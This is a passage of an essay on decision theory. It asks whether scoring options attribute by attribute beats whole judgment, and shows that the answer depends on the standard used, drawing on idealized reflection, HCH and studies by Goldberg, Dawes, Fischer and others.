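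For example, suppose Ana reads one novel that praises ambition and another that praises contentment. Her view is a number from 0 (contentment) to 1 (ambition), and it starts at 0.5. The novel about ambition moves her view halfway from its current value to 1, and the novel about contentment moves it halfway to 0.

| Order | After the first novel | After the second novel |
|---|---|---|
| Ambition, then contentment | 0.75 | 0.375 |
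| Contentment, then ambition | 0.25 | 0.625 |

She has read the same books in both cases but ends up on opposite sides of the middle. Rereading them wouldn't help, because if she kept alternating between them, her view would approach 1/3 after one book and 2/3 after the other.

The order would not matter if Ana instead averaged her starting view with the views in the two novels, since the average is 0.5 in either order. Real people may be closer to one pattern or the other, which is a question for psychology. Choosing P includes deciding which pattern an ideal reader should follow.

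One reply is that different routes might converge if people reflected for long enough. Carlsmith accepts this possibility, but nobody has observed the end of such a process. In Freivogel's simulations of reflective equilibrium, different starting points usually led to different results, although they used random sentences rather than human values.

Another reply is to tolerate some vagueness. Some people are bald, even though no exact number of hairs separates them from everyone else. Very few of Carlsmith's possible idealized selves would devote themselves to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him even if the selves disagreed about much else. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* similarly suggests that two lives may be incomparable in well-being if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one and others recommend the other.

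Vagueness seems the safer reply, since it doesn't depend on how a process nobody has seen would end. But the standard then gives no answer wherever the idealized selves are evenly divided. If half of them chose flat A and half chose flat B, they would give Ana no reason to prefer either.

Idealized reflection could also be useful even if it doesn't determine what anyone values. In the discussion below his essay, Carlsmith says he once regarded it as a reasonable bet under several theories. Careful reflection would be certain to identify what is valuable if reflection determines value. If value is instead independent of people's attitudes, reflection might still always identify it, or at least be their best chance of doing so. He has since become less confident that one can stay neutral between such theories, because views about the nature of value affect so many moral questions.

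Another participant in that discussion prefers to use idealization as a rule of thumb and proceed in small steps. People might first remove an urgent danger or a destructive conflict, then decide from that better position what to improve next. The participant adds that even these steps involve value judgments, because they could strengthen some of a person's conflicting desires and weaken others.

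### Argument, experience or a parliament of selves

Anyone who wants to specify P has to say what the person does during it, and each option brings value judgments with it.

If P consists of explicit argument, the person has to decide how much an elegant principle counts against a strong intuition, which is Giovanni's problem again. They could use whatever balance works in fields with right answers, such as physics and mathematics, but Carlsmith asks why that balance should carry over. Simplicity may be a good guide in physics because the truth there is often simple, but idealizing subjectivists don't believe there is an independent truth about value that could be simple too.

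P might consist of vivid experience. In another of Carlsmith's examples, Denny plans to buy a grand piano for $10,000, although he knows that giving the money to the Against Malaria Foundation would probably save several lives. If he vividly imagined those lives, he would donate. But he could also vividly imagine thirty years of playing the piano, so P has to specify how much attention he gives to each.

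The result also depends on which experiences are included. Suppose people who spend time in a bliss-producing machine tend to come to regard bliss as the highest good. If Denny's P includes the machine, he may end up wanting neither the piano nor the donation. Leaving the machine out would assume that it distorts people's values rather than showing them something they had missed.

P might also be a parliament in which delegates represent different sides of a person. Suppose Ana's parliament has ten delegates, of whom six prefer flat A by 1 point each and four prefer flat B by 3 points each. A wins a majority vote by six to four. If the parliament adds up the strength of the preferences instead, B wins by 12 to 6, and if it has to be unanimous, it chooses neither. The delegates could vote on which rule to use, but they would need a rule for that vote. Somebody also has to decide which sides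 of Ana get seats, including, for example, whether the part that wishes she cared less about light should have one.

Letting Ana choose P herself might seem fairer, and CEV partly does this, by using people's own wishes about who they would like to be. Carlsmith has several doubts about this approach. Ana could be as torn about procedures as she is about flats. Even if she isn't, Watson's objection to second-order desires also applies here, because her views about procedures have no obvious authority over her love of sunlight. And if her present choice determines which P is right, she can't be wrong about P. Yet she could reasonably distrust a procedure she had approved if she learned that it would make her stop caring about her sister. Letting her idealized self choose would not solve the problem, because a brainwashed Ana might approve of the brainwashing.

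Carlsmith therefore treats idealized selves as advisers whom people can trust to different degrees. He finds it useful to imagine a ghostly version of himself that can travel anywhere and has unlimited time and patience, but isn't much cleverer than he is. He trusts this ghost partly because he can still understand it. If it built a whole civilization of ghosts to think further, he would at first be inclined to defer to them, but would become less confident as they became harder to understand.

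On this view, idealized reflection can't be the final standard, because each person still has to decide how far to trust it. A friend of Carlsmith's was upset by the thought that his idealized self might turn out like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith thinks the friend would be free to reject that self and the procedure that produced it.

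## How the choice of standard can decide the comparison

Ana could score her table against her first impression, her view after a week's thought, or a guess at what she would want if she were better informed. Changing the standard can change which method scores highest, even if the methods' answers stay the same.

### A hundred invented choices

Suppose Ana compares 100 pairs of flats. She gives an immediate overall verdict on each pair, then makes a table for it. The two methods give the same verdict on 70 pairs and different verdicts on the other 30.

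If Ana's immediate verdicts are the standard, whole judgment scores 100 and the tables score 70. The scores are reversed if the tables are the standard. Anyone who knew how often the methods disagreed could have predicted these scores without knowing anything about Ana or the flats.

Any other standard has to side with one method or the other on each disputed pair, because there are only two flats to choose from. Let a be the number of agreed pairs on which the standard gives the same verdict as both methods, and let k be the number of disputed pairs on which it sides with the tables. Then

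score of the tables = a + k

score of whole judgment = a + (30 − k)

The tables therefore win only if k is more than 15.

| Standard | a | k | Tables | Whole judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate verdicts themselves | 70 | 0 | 70 | 100 |
| The tables themselves | 70 | 30 | 100 | 70 |
| A third standard that leans towards the tables | 60 | 18 | 78 | 72 |
| A third standard that leans the other way | 60 | 12 | 72 | 78 |

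The agreed pairs have no effect on which method wins. If the standard rejected all 70 agreed pairs and k were 18, the tables would still win by 18 to 12, although both methods would perform terribly. A win can also be luck, since a standard that decided the disputed pairs by coin toss would favor the tables on 18 or more of them about 18% of the time.

The disputed pairs are also likely to be the close ones, and Rawls's conditions would leave many of them without a considered judgment. If 24 of the 30 had none, the comparison would depend on the other six.

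### When the ideal is a very large decomposition

Christiano proposed HCH, an imagined tree of people who consult copies of themselves, as a definition of a person's enlightened judgment. Anyone who accepts this definition is using a very large decomposition as the standard.

An earlier text of his, *Implementing our considered judgment*, gives a more formal version. A person has a few days to answer a question. They can reason, write programs, run experiments and talk to friends, and they can also put any other question to an oracle, J. Let R(J) stand for the answers the person would give with J's help. J reflects the person's considered judgment if

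J = R(J)

If the person spent a few days on any question with J's help, they would reach J's own answer. Christiano calls this considered judgment, but it is a form of idealized reflection because nobody has an oracle like J.

With J as the standard, J scores 100 by definition, but Ana's table need not, because it is one evening's work on four attributes. J might agree with her tables on 25 of the 30 disputed pairs, or on five. Christiano expects people to ask J how to approach a question as well as what the answer is, and J might tell Ana to forget the table and go and stand in both kitchens. But J and the table both depend heavily on considerations that somebody has put into words, so they may well miss some of the same things, which gives the table an advantage but doesn't guarantee that it wins.

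Christiano's clearest reason for trusting J comes from chess. To find out whether White can win from a position, the person asks J about every position that White could reach in one move. Each of those questions leads to questions about the next move, and so on until the position is already checkmate and the person just reports the result. If everyone is careful, including about games that repeat positions, all the answers further up will be right too. Decomposition succeeds here because the rules of chess determine the results at the bottom, whatever anyone thinks. But when Ana asks which flat to take, the questions at the bottom are more like "How much would I mind the lorries?", and only a person's judgment can answer them.

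Circular questions are a bigger problem when no rules settle the answer. Suppose Ana would choose whichever flat her sister recommended on reflection, and her sister would recommend whichever flat Ana chose on reflection. If J answers "A" to both questions, or "B" to both, a few days of thought will leave the answers unchanged. Both versions of J meet the definition, but they differ on which flat is right.

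Christiano also considers a four-year-old. Even with such an oracle, the child's judgment about political economy would probably be no better than a knee-jerk reaction. He hopes that adults are different, because they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the answer. This seems plausible, but it means that he must be judging the procedure's results by some standard other than J = R(J). If meeting that condition were enough to make a judgment right, the child's answers would be right for the child, yet Christiano calls them unreasonable.

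A different ideal could favour whole judgment. Suppose the standard is what Ana would prefer after imagining a year in each flat vividly and accurately, as in David Lewis's theory. This definition does not mention attributes, weights or subquestions. She ends by reacting to each life as a whole, so her preference may reflect what she liked about flat B and could not explain. But she would also have imagined 250 mornings of lorries, which her first impression left out. We cannot tell from the definition alone how many of the 30 pairs would be decided in favour of the tables.

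Two people could therefore agree that idealized reflection is the right standard and still disagree about which method comes closer to it. If one of them means HCH and the other means vivid imagination, more data about Ana won't resolve the dispute.

### Superhuman moral reasoning without "true values"

Some people in AI alignment think this search for the right ideal is a mistake. In their view, humans have no hidden set of true values for a system to match. They still think a large group of simulated people who divided up questions could reason about morality better than any human, if the group tried hard enough to work out what superhumanly good moral reasoning would conclude. People would recognize this reasoning by the signs they already look for. It would be careful and cosmopolitan, draw on experience of the world, avoid what people regard as bias, and lead to outcomes that ordinary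 people think are good.

This idea is attractive because people do tell better moral reasoning from worse without first agreeing on what value is. For example, someone can point out that a friend has ignored half the people affected by a decision without having a theory of true values.

But the signs are a standard too, and some of them describe how the reasoning works rather than its outcomes. Suppose judges give each method up to ten points for careful deliberation and up to ten for good outcomes. The factored group gets 9 for deliberation and 6 for outcomes, while a wise person who answers from experience gets 3 and 8. The group wins 15 to 11, though it would lose 8 to 6 on outcomes alone. People may judge this way, since De Neys and Raoelison's participants preferred deliberative reasoners to equally accurate intuitive ones.

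Deliberation might deserve credit as evidence that a method will do well on new questions. In that case, someone needs to show that deliberation predicts good results, and the judges should not count it again once they know the results. Or people might value deliberation for its own sake, in which case the factored group gets credit for deliberating, whatever its results.

Even if the group scores perfectly on every sign, concluding that people should do what it recommends requires a further assumption. That assumption may be reasonable, and scientists make comparable ones whenever they treat the past as a guide to the future. The assumption about the group is easier to accept while people can still follow its reasoning, because they learned to use words like "careful" and "unbiased" about one another. If the reasoning took three million years of work, people would have to rely on the group's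 own report that it had been careful.

So we may be able to compare the methods without true values, but we still need a standard. The proposal's standard is what people would recognize as good reasoning, rather than what they value, and the way they recognize it may favour one of the methods.

### When immediate verdicts favour the table

In the example with 100 pairs, using immediate verdicts as the standard guaranteed that whole judgment would win, because each verdict was scored against itself. If the standard is instead a fresh verdict that Ana gives on another day, the table can win.

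Suppose that, for each pair, Ana has a stable leaning toward the flat she would pick most often if she could see both many times and forget her earlier visits. A single snap verdict matches this leaning 80% of the time, and her table matches it 85%. Suppose also that the errors are independent of one another.

The table agrees with a fresh snap verdict if both match her leaning or both miss it. Two misses count as agreement because there is only one other flat to pick. The chance that they agree is

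0.85 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.68 + 0.03 = 0.71

The chance that an earlier snap verdict agrees with the fresh one is

0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68

The table therefore predicts what Ana will say at the door slightly better than what she said there last time.

| Standard | Earlier snap verdict | Table |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier snap verdict itself | 100% | 71% |
| A fresh snap verdict | 68% | 71% |
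| Ana's stable leaning | 80% | 85% |

More generally, if the table matches her leaning with probability d and a snap verdict does so with probability s, the table's lead when both are scored against a fresh snap verdict is (d − s)(2s − 1). As long as s is above one half, the method that matches her leaning more often also matches the fresh verdict more often. Random error in the standard shrinks the lead, here from five points to three, but doesn't change which method is ahead.

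The table wins in this example because it is steadier, but Ana could also get steadier results without scoring attributes. If she gave three independent snap verdicts and went with the majority, she would match her leaning 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896 of the time, or nearly 90%, which is more often than the table does.

People sometimes give different answers when asked the same moral question again. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), researchers asked the same people which of two patients should get a kidney, repeating the same questions in ten sessions over two weeks and changing only their order. The paper warns that unstable answers could put AI tools at odds with the people whose judgments they were trained on, since surveys usually ask each question only once.

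But some of this variation may not be random error. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) distinguishes noise in people's answers from changes in their preferences, and reports that many participants gave noticeably different weights to the patients' features in different sessions. If Ana's leaning shifts while she is viewing flats, last month's table may give consistent answers that no longer match what she wants.

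The result also depends heavily on Ana's errors being independent. Suppose every viewing is on a Sunday, so she doesn't know about the lorries and picks the wrong flat every time on 10 of the 100 pairs. Her leaning now has to mean something like what she would pick if she knew about the street, since her most frequent verdict on those pairs is mistaken. Suppose her other mistakes are random and she still matches her leaning 80% of the time overall. An earlier snap verdict now predicts a fresh one about 82% of the time, because it repeats the same ten mistakes. The table still predicts a fresh verdict 71% of the time, if it is equally accurate on all the pairs. Even a table that always matched her leaning would be right only 80% of the time, less often than the earlier snap verdict.

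Just three such pairs out of 100 are enough to reverse the original result, putting an earlier snap verdict ahead by about 72% to 71%. The noise exception is real, but in a close contest it applies only when errors are almost entirely random.

### Models that outpredict the people they copy

Psychologists have found something similar with real judges. Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to distinguish psychotic from neurotic patients based on 861 patients' scores on a personality questionnaire with 11 scales. He modeled each psychologist as the weighted sum of the 11 scores that best reproduced that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the patients' diagnoses to calculate the weights.

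For 86% of the psychologists, the model built from their ratings predicted the diagnoses better than they did. When Goldberg built each model from a tenth of the cases and tested it on the rest, 72% of the models were still more accurate than their psychologists. The improvement was small. The psychologists' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the models.

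Goldberg's explanation is that people get tired, bored and distracted, so they don't follow their own strategy consistently, whereas a formula does. An equation shows what the model gains and loses:

judge's correlation = G·Rₑ·Rₛ + C·√(1 − Rₑ²)·√(1 − Rₛ²)

model's correlation = G·Rₑ

Rₑ measures how well a weighted sum of the scores can predict the diagnoses, and Rₛ measures how well a second weighted sum can predict the psychologist's ratings. G is the correlation between the two sums. C is the correlation between what the sums leave unexplained in the diagnoses and in the ratings, so it covers any skill that a weighted sum misses, such as noticing an informative combination of scores.

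For the typical psychologist, G was 0.68, Rₑ was 0.46, Rₛ was 0.77 and C was 0.08. The model's correlation is therefore 0.68 × 0.46, or about 0.31. The psychologist's correlation is that figure multiplied by Rₛ, which gives 0.24, plus about 0.05 for the skill that the model misses. So the model gained slightly more from its consistency than it lost by missing that skill.

Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists worked better still, with a correlation of 0.35. A model of this average did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the inconsistency, so the model could remove little more, and it still missed some of the psychologists' skill. This fits the invented example, in which three snap verdicts did better than the table.

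But noise is probably not the whole explanation. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared models of judges with formulas whose weights were random, except that each score counted in the right direction. If the models succeed because they follow the judge's strategy more consistently than the judge does, the judge's weights should beat random ones. The table gives average correlations with each standard.

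| Task | Standard | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | Diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | First-year grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Students' grades, judged at Oregon | First-year grades | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Success in graduate school | Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
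| Values of ellipses | The experimenters' formula | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every study. Dawes concludes that people are good at knowing what to look for and bad at combining what they find. In one study he describes, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and rated overall severity. The severity ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula using the coded features did.

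Ana shouldn't assume that her weights matter as little. Dawes notes that two weighted sums usually give similar results as long as the attributes are not negatively correlated. For example, if X and Y are uncorrelated and vary equally, X + 2Y and 2X + Y have a correlation of 0.8. If X and Y have a correlation of −0.5, the correlation between the two sums falls to 0.5. Flats often involve this trade-off because landlords charge more for light and a short commute. Her two flats do, which is why moving a tenth of the weight changed the winner.

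The standards in these studies, such as a diagnosis, a student's grades or a patient's survival, were defined independently of the judge's and the model's predictions. Faculty ratings are also judgments, but Dawes used them because they largely determined what jobs the students got. None of the five standards was what the judge valued.

The type of standard may affect how much a model helps. Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, combined 35 studies and found that models outperformed judges by more when the standard was objective, such as a bankruptcy, than when it was subjective or a test score. One subjective standard was a single physician's opinion of how severe patients' heart failure was. The studies also differed in their tasks and judges, so the standard may not explain the whole difference.

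Goldberg intended his method for cases in which nobody has recorded the right answers. He argued that if models are more accurate than judges where the answers are known, they probably are elsewhere too. That is reasonable for his example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre, because each caller will or will not attempt suicide, whether or not anyone keeps records. The argument is harder to apply to values, because people disagree about what would count as the right answer. A model of Ana could improve on her verdicts if they are noisy evidence of a stable leaning. But if her verdict at the door constitutes her values, the model is wrong whenever it departs from that verdict.

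A model also preserves any bias that the judge shows consistently. Goldberg quotes an earlier book on personnel selection, which warns that if judges share a misconception about some piece of information, a system that imitates them will also weight it wrongly. For example, a formula based on a prejudiced landlord's judgments would apply the same prejudice consistently.

Dawes includes one case that depended on values. In 1974, the Denver police wanted to change to a hollow-point bullet, and civil liberties groups objected. The researchers Hammond and Adelman asked the policymakers which considerations mattered and had ballistics experts rate bullets on each one. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers used equal ones. They found a bullet that was better at stopping an attacker than the existing one and less likely to injure people. The city council and the other parties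 accepted it. Since it was better on every consideration, people with very different weights could all prefer it to the existing bullet. Their acceptance is weaker evidence that equal weights were right, because other bullets might have suited some of them better.

### Fixed, tilted and open comparisons

A comparison is **fixed by definition** if the standard is the output of one of the methods being compared, as when a snap verdict is scored against itself or HCH against HCH. That method cannot lose, and collecting more cases only gives a more exact count of how often the others disagree with it. The definition may still be a good one, but someone has to argue for it on grounds other than the comparison's result. Whether support from the method itself could count is a separate question about circularity.

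A comparison is **tilted by shared method** if the standard is separate from both methods but is likely to repeat the mistakes of one of them. This happens when snap verdicts from one Sunday are judged against snap verdicts from another. It also happens when a table is judged against considered judgments that must come with written reasons, since both tend to leave out whatever is hard to write down. The favoured method can still lose. In the example with three persistent mistakes, the table would have won if it had matched Ana's leaning 87% of the time instead of 85%, but with ten such mistakes no table could have won.

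Dawes describes research on couples that shows how this can happen. People recorded how often they made love and how often they argued, and the first number minus the second was used as a crude formula to predict how happy they said they were. The formula's correlation with their ratings was 0.40 in an Oregon study of 27 people and 0.81 in a Texas study of 28 couples. Dawes suggests that the Texas correlation may have been higher because the couples there rated their happiness after keeping the record rather than before. One participant decided to get a divorce when she realized she was fighting more than loving. The samples were small and came from different places, but if Dawes is right, the formula did better in Texas partly because people had used the two counts to judge their relationships. Ana's evening with her table could affect her considered judgment in the same way.

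A comparison is **open** if neither method has influenced the standard and the standard is no more likely to share one method's mistakes than the other's. Goldberg's comparison of psychologists with models of their judgments comes close, because the psychologists had not made the diagnoses used as the standard. Decision analysts have also compared decomposed judgments with whole ones, using standards that vary in independence.

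The same pair of methods can belong in any of these groups, depending on how someone scores them. An open comparison can also test something other than what a person values. Ana could time the journey from each flat and fairly test whether her table or her first impression had predicted it better. She would learn which method to trust for predicting journey times, but not how much a short journey is worth to her.

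## Studies comparing decomposed and whole judgments

In the 1970s, decision analysts recommended decomposed judgment because they thought whole judgment was unreliable. People who rated an option with many attributes seemed to attend to only a few of them, and their ratings contained considerable random error. Yet to show that decomposition worked, analysts usually checked whether its results agreed with the same people's whole judgments. In *Importance Weight Assessment for Additive, Riskless Preference Functions*, John and Edwards (1978) asked "what need is there for a model of any kind" if whole judgments are a valid standard, since people could then simply rank the options.

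Fischer (1972), in *Four Methods for Assessing Multi-Attribute Utilities*, discusses two ways to validate an evaluation procedure. One is external validation, which uses a standard defined independently of the procedure. For example, an investor cares about a company's earnings growth only because it helps predict returns, so researchers can compare the investor's evaluations with later returns. Fischer knew of only two experiments of this kind, and decomposition did slightly better than whole judgment in both.

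Convergent validation checks whether procedures that are supposed to measure the same thing give similar results. In most earlier studies, average correlations between people's decomposed and whole judgments ranged from the low 0.80s to the high 0.90s. Huber, Daneshgar and Ford found correlations only in the low 0.60s. Fischer suggests that noise in the whole judgments, rather than any weakness of decomposition, may have caused these lower correlations.

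He may be right, but his explanation needs its own evidence. If high agreement supports decomposition and low agreement counts against whole judgment, no result could count against decomposition. Researchers can avoid this by asking people to judge the same options twice, which measures the noise directly. Suppose Ana repeats both methods a week later, and the correlation between her first and second results is 0.7 for her whole ratings and 0.9 for the totals in her table. If both methods measured exactly the same thing with independent errors, the correlation between them would be √(0.7 × 0.9), or about 0.79, so noise alone would not explain a correlation of 0.62.

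### Fischer's cars and jobs

Fischer's first experiment used five students, after he dropped a sixth who had not finished. They judged 12 imaginary compact cars described by three attributes, such as fuel economy, and 18 described by nine. Each student judged every car as a whole in three ways:

- by rating it from 0 to 100
- by naming the difference in dollars between its value and that of an average car
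- by comparing it with a gamble between the best and worst cars, and naming the chance of winning the best one that would make the gamble equally attractive

Fischer introduced decomposition only at this point. The students went through the attributes one at a time and built a decomposed version of each method. The results of these versions generally agreed closely with the students' whole judgments.

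Fischer also tested how well the methods agreed with one another within each group, the three decomposed and the three whole. He rescaled each set of scores to run from 0 to 100 so he could measure the average gap between two methods' scores for the same car. The table gives the median student's results for the cars with nine attributes.

| Methods compared | Average gap, decomposed | Average gap, whole | Rank correlation, decomposed | Rank correlation, whole |
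|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating and dollars | 6 | 9 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Rating and gamble | 6 | 15 | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| Dollars and gamble | 9 | 15 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Fischer takes the smaller gaps as support for the claim that decomposition reduces random error. That is plausible, but some of the agreement might arise because all three decomposed methods added up the attributes, whereas a student judging whole cars could have combined them differently each time. The rankings also support decomposition less than the gaps do. For cars with three attributes, the whole judgments agreed better on the order in two of the three comparisons.

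In the second experiment, ten engineering and business students rated 27 imaginary job offers, covering every combination of three salaries, three cities and three types of work. Each student described the types of work, from "very good" to "fair", to suit their own interests. After rating each job as a whole, the students scored and weighted the attributes.

For the median student, the decomposed score differed from the whole rating of the same job by an average of 7 points out of 100. The students had also rated five of the jobs twice, and the two ratings differed by an average of 6 points, so a decomposed score was almost as close to a student's whole rating as a second whole rating was. Fischer's 1977 paper reports a similar result for jobs with three attributes, but the tasks are so alike that treating the two reports as independent evidence would be unwise.

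The students had only three attributes to consider, all listed for them. Fischer acknowledges that giving people the list increases agreement between the two judgments, because both then use the same information. In real life, a whole judgment can reflect something the person never thought to put on the list. He considers this a limitation of virtually all psychological studies of such preferences, and adds that making the list may be one of the hardest parts of a real decision. He also calls having only fifteen participants in total a serious limitation, because they differed a good deal from one another.

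A study closer to Ana's situation found less agreement. John and Edwards describe an experiment by von Winterfeldt and Edwards in which four people evaluated apartments with fourteen attributes. The correlations between their decomposed and whole judgments ranged from 0.49 to 0.82.

### What agreement can hide

Two methods can agree because they share a mistake, such as believing a brochure that exaggerates the size of flat B.

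A high correlation can also hide the most important disagreement, which is about the best option. Suppose Ana ranks ten flats as wholes, and her table gives the same order but with the top two swapped. The rank correlation is 0.99, but which flat she rents would depend on which method she used.

John and Edwards also point out that researchers often calculated correlations over sets that included dominated options, meaning options worse than some other option in at least one respect and better in none. No sensible person would choose a dominated flat, yet including one makes different methods look more alike, because almost any method will rank it below the flat that dominates it. Without such options, the attributes tend to be negatively correlated, and the choice of weights matters much more, as it did for Ana's two flats.

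If people judge wholes badly because they have too much to keep in mind, their whole and decomposed judgments should agree less as decisions become more complex. Morera and Budescu (1998), in *A Psychometric Analysis of the Divide-and-Conquer Principle in Multicriteria Decision-Making*, tested this with two popular decomposition procedures. SMARTS works like Ana's table, with weights that allow for the range of each scale. The analytic hierarchy process (AHP) derives weights from comparisons between pairs of attributes. Complexity did not significantly affect agreement with whole judgments for either procedure.

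### Stability over time

Morera and Budescu also tested whether decomposed judgments were more stable over time than whole ones, as the principle of "divide and conquer" implies. The principle did not hold for AHP on a rank-order measure of stability. On a linear measure, the trends for SMARTS were opposite to the predicted effect of complexity. The results for decomposition therefore depended partly on the procedure and the measure.

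An earlier thesis, *An Investigation of Decomposed and Holistic Judgments in Multiattribute Decision Making* (Morera, 1997), compared the same two procedures by three standards: agreement between methods, stability over time, and agreement with an objective criterion. Morera concluded that how generally "divide and conquer" holds depends on the standard chosen. This study found the same pattern in real participants as in the example of Ana's hundred invented choices.

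Ravinder (1992), in *Random Error in Holistic Evaluations and Additive Decompositions of Multi-attribute Utility*, obtained a result more favourable to decomposition. One group judged options with three attributes and another judged options with five. Both groups made whole and decomposed judgments, and repeated them so that Ravinder could estimate the random error. In both groups, the decomposed judgments contained significantly less random error than the whole judgments. The number of attributes did not significantly affect the error in the decomposed judgments.

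Ravinder describes this as an improvement in the quality of people's judgments, which is true if quality means having less random error. But repeating a judgment cannot reveal a consistent mistake, like the one Ana made about the lorries every Sunday.

More consistent scores don't necessarily produce a more consistent ranking. In *Effects of Decomposition Level on the Intrarater Reliability of Multiattribute Alternative Evaluation*, Cho (1992) had people evaluate six imaginary jobs at four levels of detail, from a single overall rating to ratings on twelve specific attributes, and then repeat the evaluations two weeks later. The more attributes people used, the less each job's score changed between sessions, although each further increase in detail helped less. But the correlations between the two sessions did not differ significantly across the levels. Cho concludes that decomposition may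 not make people's order of preference more consistent, which is often what matters when they have to choose.

One possible explanation is that averaging shrinks the real differences between options along with the errors. Suppose the real differences in Ana's whole ratings of many flats have a standard deviation of 20 points, and her random error has a standard deviation of 10. The correlation between two sessions would be

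20² / (20² + 10²) = 0.8

Now suppose she averages her scores on four unrelated attributes, each with the same spread and the same independent error. Averaging halves the error to 5 points, but it also halves the spread between flats to 10, so the correlation is

10² / (10² + 5²) = 0.8

Her scores would typically change half as much between sessions, but she would be just as likely to change her mind about which of two flats was better. Fischer guarded against this in his experiment with cars by rescaling every set of scores to the same range. Studies that report only the size of the changes are harder to interpret.

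### Jobs taken and diamond prices

Huber, Daneshgar and Ford used the job each participant eventually took as a standard, in addition to whole ratings. According to John and Edwards, the researchers compared two sources of weights for a five-attribute formula. They either asked people directly how important each attribute was or used regression to infer the weights from people's whole ratings of jobs.

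| Participants | Source of weights | Average correlation with whole ratings | Formula ranked the job taken first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced | Stated directly | 0.62 | 10 of 15 |
| Experienced | Derived from whole ratings | 0.80 | 7 of 15 |
| Inexperienced | Stated directly | 0.67 | 8 of 15 |
| Inexperienced | Derived from whole ratings | 0.41 | 2 of 15 |

For the experienced participants, which weights did better depended on the standard. The derived weights came closer to the participants' whole ratings, but the directly stated weights more often predicted the job they took. The first comparison favoured the derived weights because the researchers had calculated them from whole ratings, although they adjusted the correlations to allow for this. The second comparison depends on a difference of only three people.

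John and Edwards consider the job a person took to be closer to an objective criterion than a rating, because the person had to live with that job. But it was still the same person's choice, and it also depended on employers. Many jobs were filled before the candidates could get an interview, so some people may have taken a job that was not their favourite. Both formulas added up scores on the attributes, so the study compares two ways of finding weights rather than a formula with unaided whole judgment.

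John and Edwards also ran an experiment of their own in which they knew the right answer because they had invented it. In *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights* (John and Edwards, 1978), nine students each saw 100 imaginary diamonds with ratings from 0 to 10 for cut, colour, clarity and carats. They guessed the price of each diamond and then saw the true price, which a computer had calculated as

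price = 200 × cut + 50 × colour + 100 × clarity + 400 × carats + 500 + random error

Nobody showed the students this rule. After the last diamond, they stated how important each attribute was relative to the others. John and Edwards then calculated the diamonds' values using different sets of weights and compared these values with those from the true weights.

| Weights | Median correlation with the values from the true weights |
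|---|---|
| Derived from the students' price guesses | 0.97 |
| Stated directly by the students | 0.94 |
| All on carats | 0.86 |
| Equal | 0.76 |

The students could therefore state most of what they had learned, although three of the nine gave weights that did not match their own guesses. The guesses contained slightly better information about the rule than the stated weights did, but they were noisy. Over the last 50 diamonds, the median correlation between guesses and true prices was only 0.76, and a student could have done better by looking at carats alone. A formula using the typical student's stated weights would have had a correlation of about 0.91 with the true prices (the 0.94 in the table multiplied by 0.97, the correlation that the best possible weights achieved).

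The test favored decomposition, so the result is weaker evidence for it than it looks. The students guessed prices while they were still learning and stated their weights only at the end. More importantly, the true price was a weighted sum of four listed attributes, with none of the interactions between attributes that such a formula misses. The students were also learning somebody else's valuation, and their success doesn't guarantee that Ana can state how much she cares about light.

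Ana's choice is more like a version of the experiment in which good colour tended to go with poor clarity, and a good cut with a low carat rating. Only four students took part in it, and two did not learn the rule well. John and Edwards call its comparison of weighting methods inconclusive.

### Predicting a person's own choices

Another possible standard is a set of choices the person makes separately from the judgments being tested. *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* used this standard with 70 people, who evaluated imaginary college applicants on two test scores, school grades and extracurricular activity. Each person also chose between the applicants in 20 pairs, and the experiment tested how well formulas with different weights predicted these choices. Some weights came from regressions on 10 or 15 whole judgments, and others from methods such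 as dividing 100 points among the attributes.

The methods predicted about equally well on average, except that equal weights did clearly worse. Dawes, however, had found that equal weights beat the judges' own weights when the standard was an outcome such as a student's later grades. The choice of standard may explain this difference. Equal weights contain no information about a particular person, so they could predict grades well but miss how one person's preferences differ from another's.

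Arkes, González-Vallejo and colleagues (2010), in *Assessing the merits and faults of holistic and disaggregated judgments*, compared overall ratings with formulas that combine separate ratings. In the first two of their three studies, participants rated colleges overall and rated each college's characteristics separately. They also chose between pairs of colleges. The combined ratings matched these choices better than the overall ratings did, but in the second study this was true only for a set of 10 colleges and not for a set of 60.

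Choosing between two colleges is presumably a whole judgment too, so for the smaller set, decomposition predicted one kind of whole judgment better than another kind of whole judgment did. Similarly, Ana's table predicted her fresh verdicts better than her earlier verdicts did. The combined ratings were also more closely related to the colleges' listed characteristics, but this is weaker evidence in their favour, since a sum of ratings of those characteristics depends on little else.

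The order of the tasks could affect any such comparison. Scoring the attributes first might change which college a person prefers, a possibility Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler tested in 1991. Fischer avoided this by collecting all the whole judgments before mentioning decomposition, but his students could then have remembered those judgments when they chose their weights.

### Which procedure people prefer

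Participants in all three of Arkes and colleagues' studies preferred giving overall ratings, even though separate ratings did better on the statistical measures. The third study, in which people evaluated job applicants, explored a possible reason, which the researchers call "gamesmanship". An overall rating makes it easier for judges to count something that appeals to them but shouldn't matter. For example, an interviewer could rate an applicant higher for supporting the same football team without having to write "football" on the form. Participants generally distinguished more sharply between the most and least relevant characteristics when they gave separate ratings, which fits this explanation.

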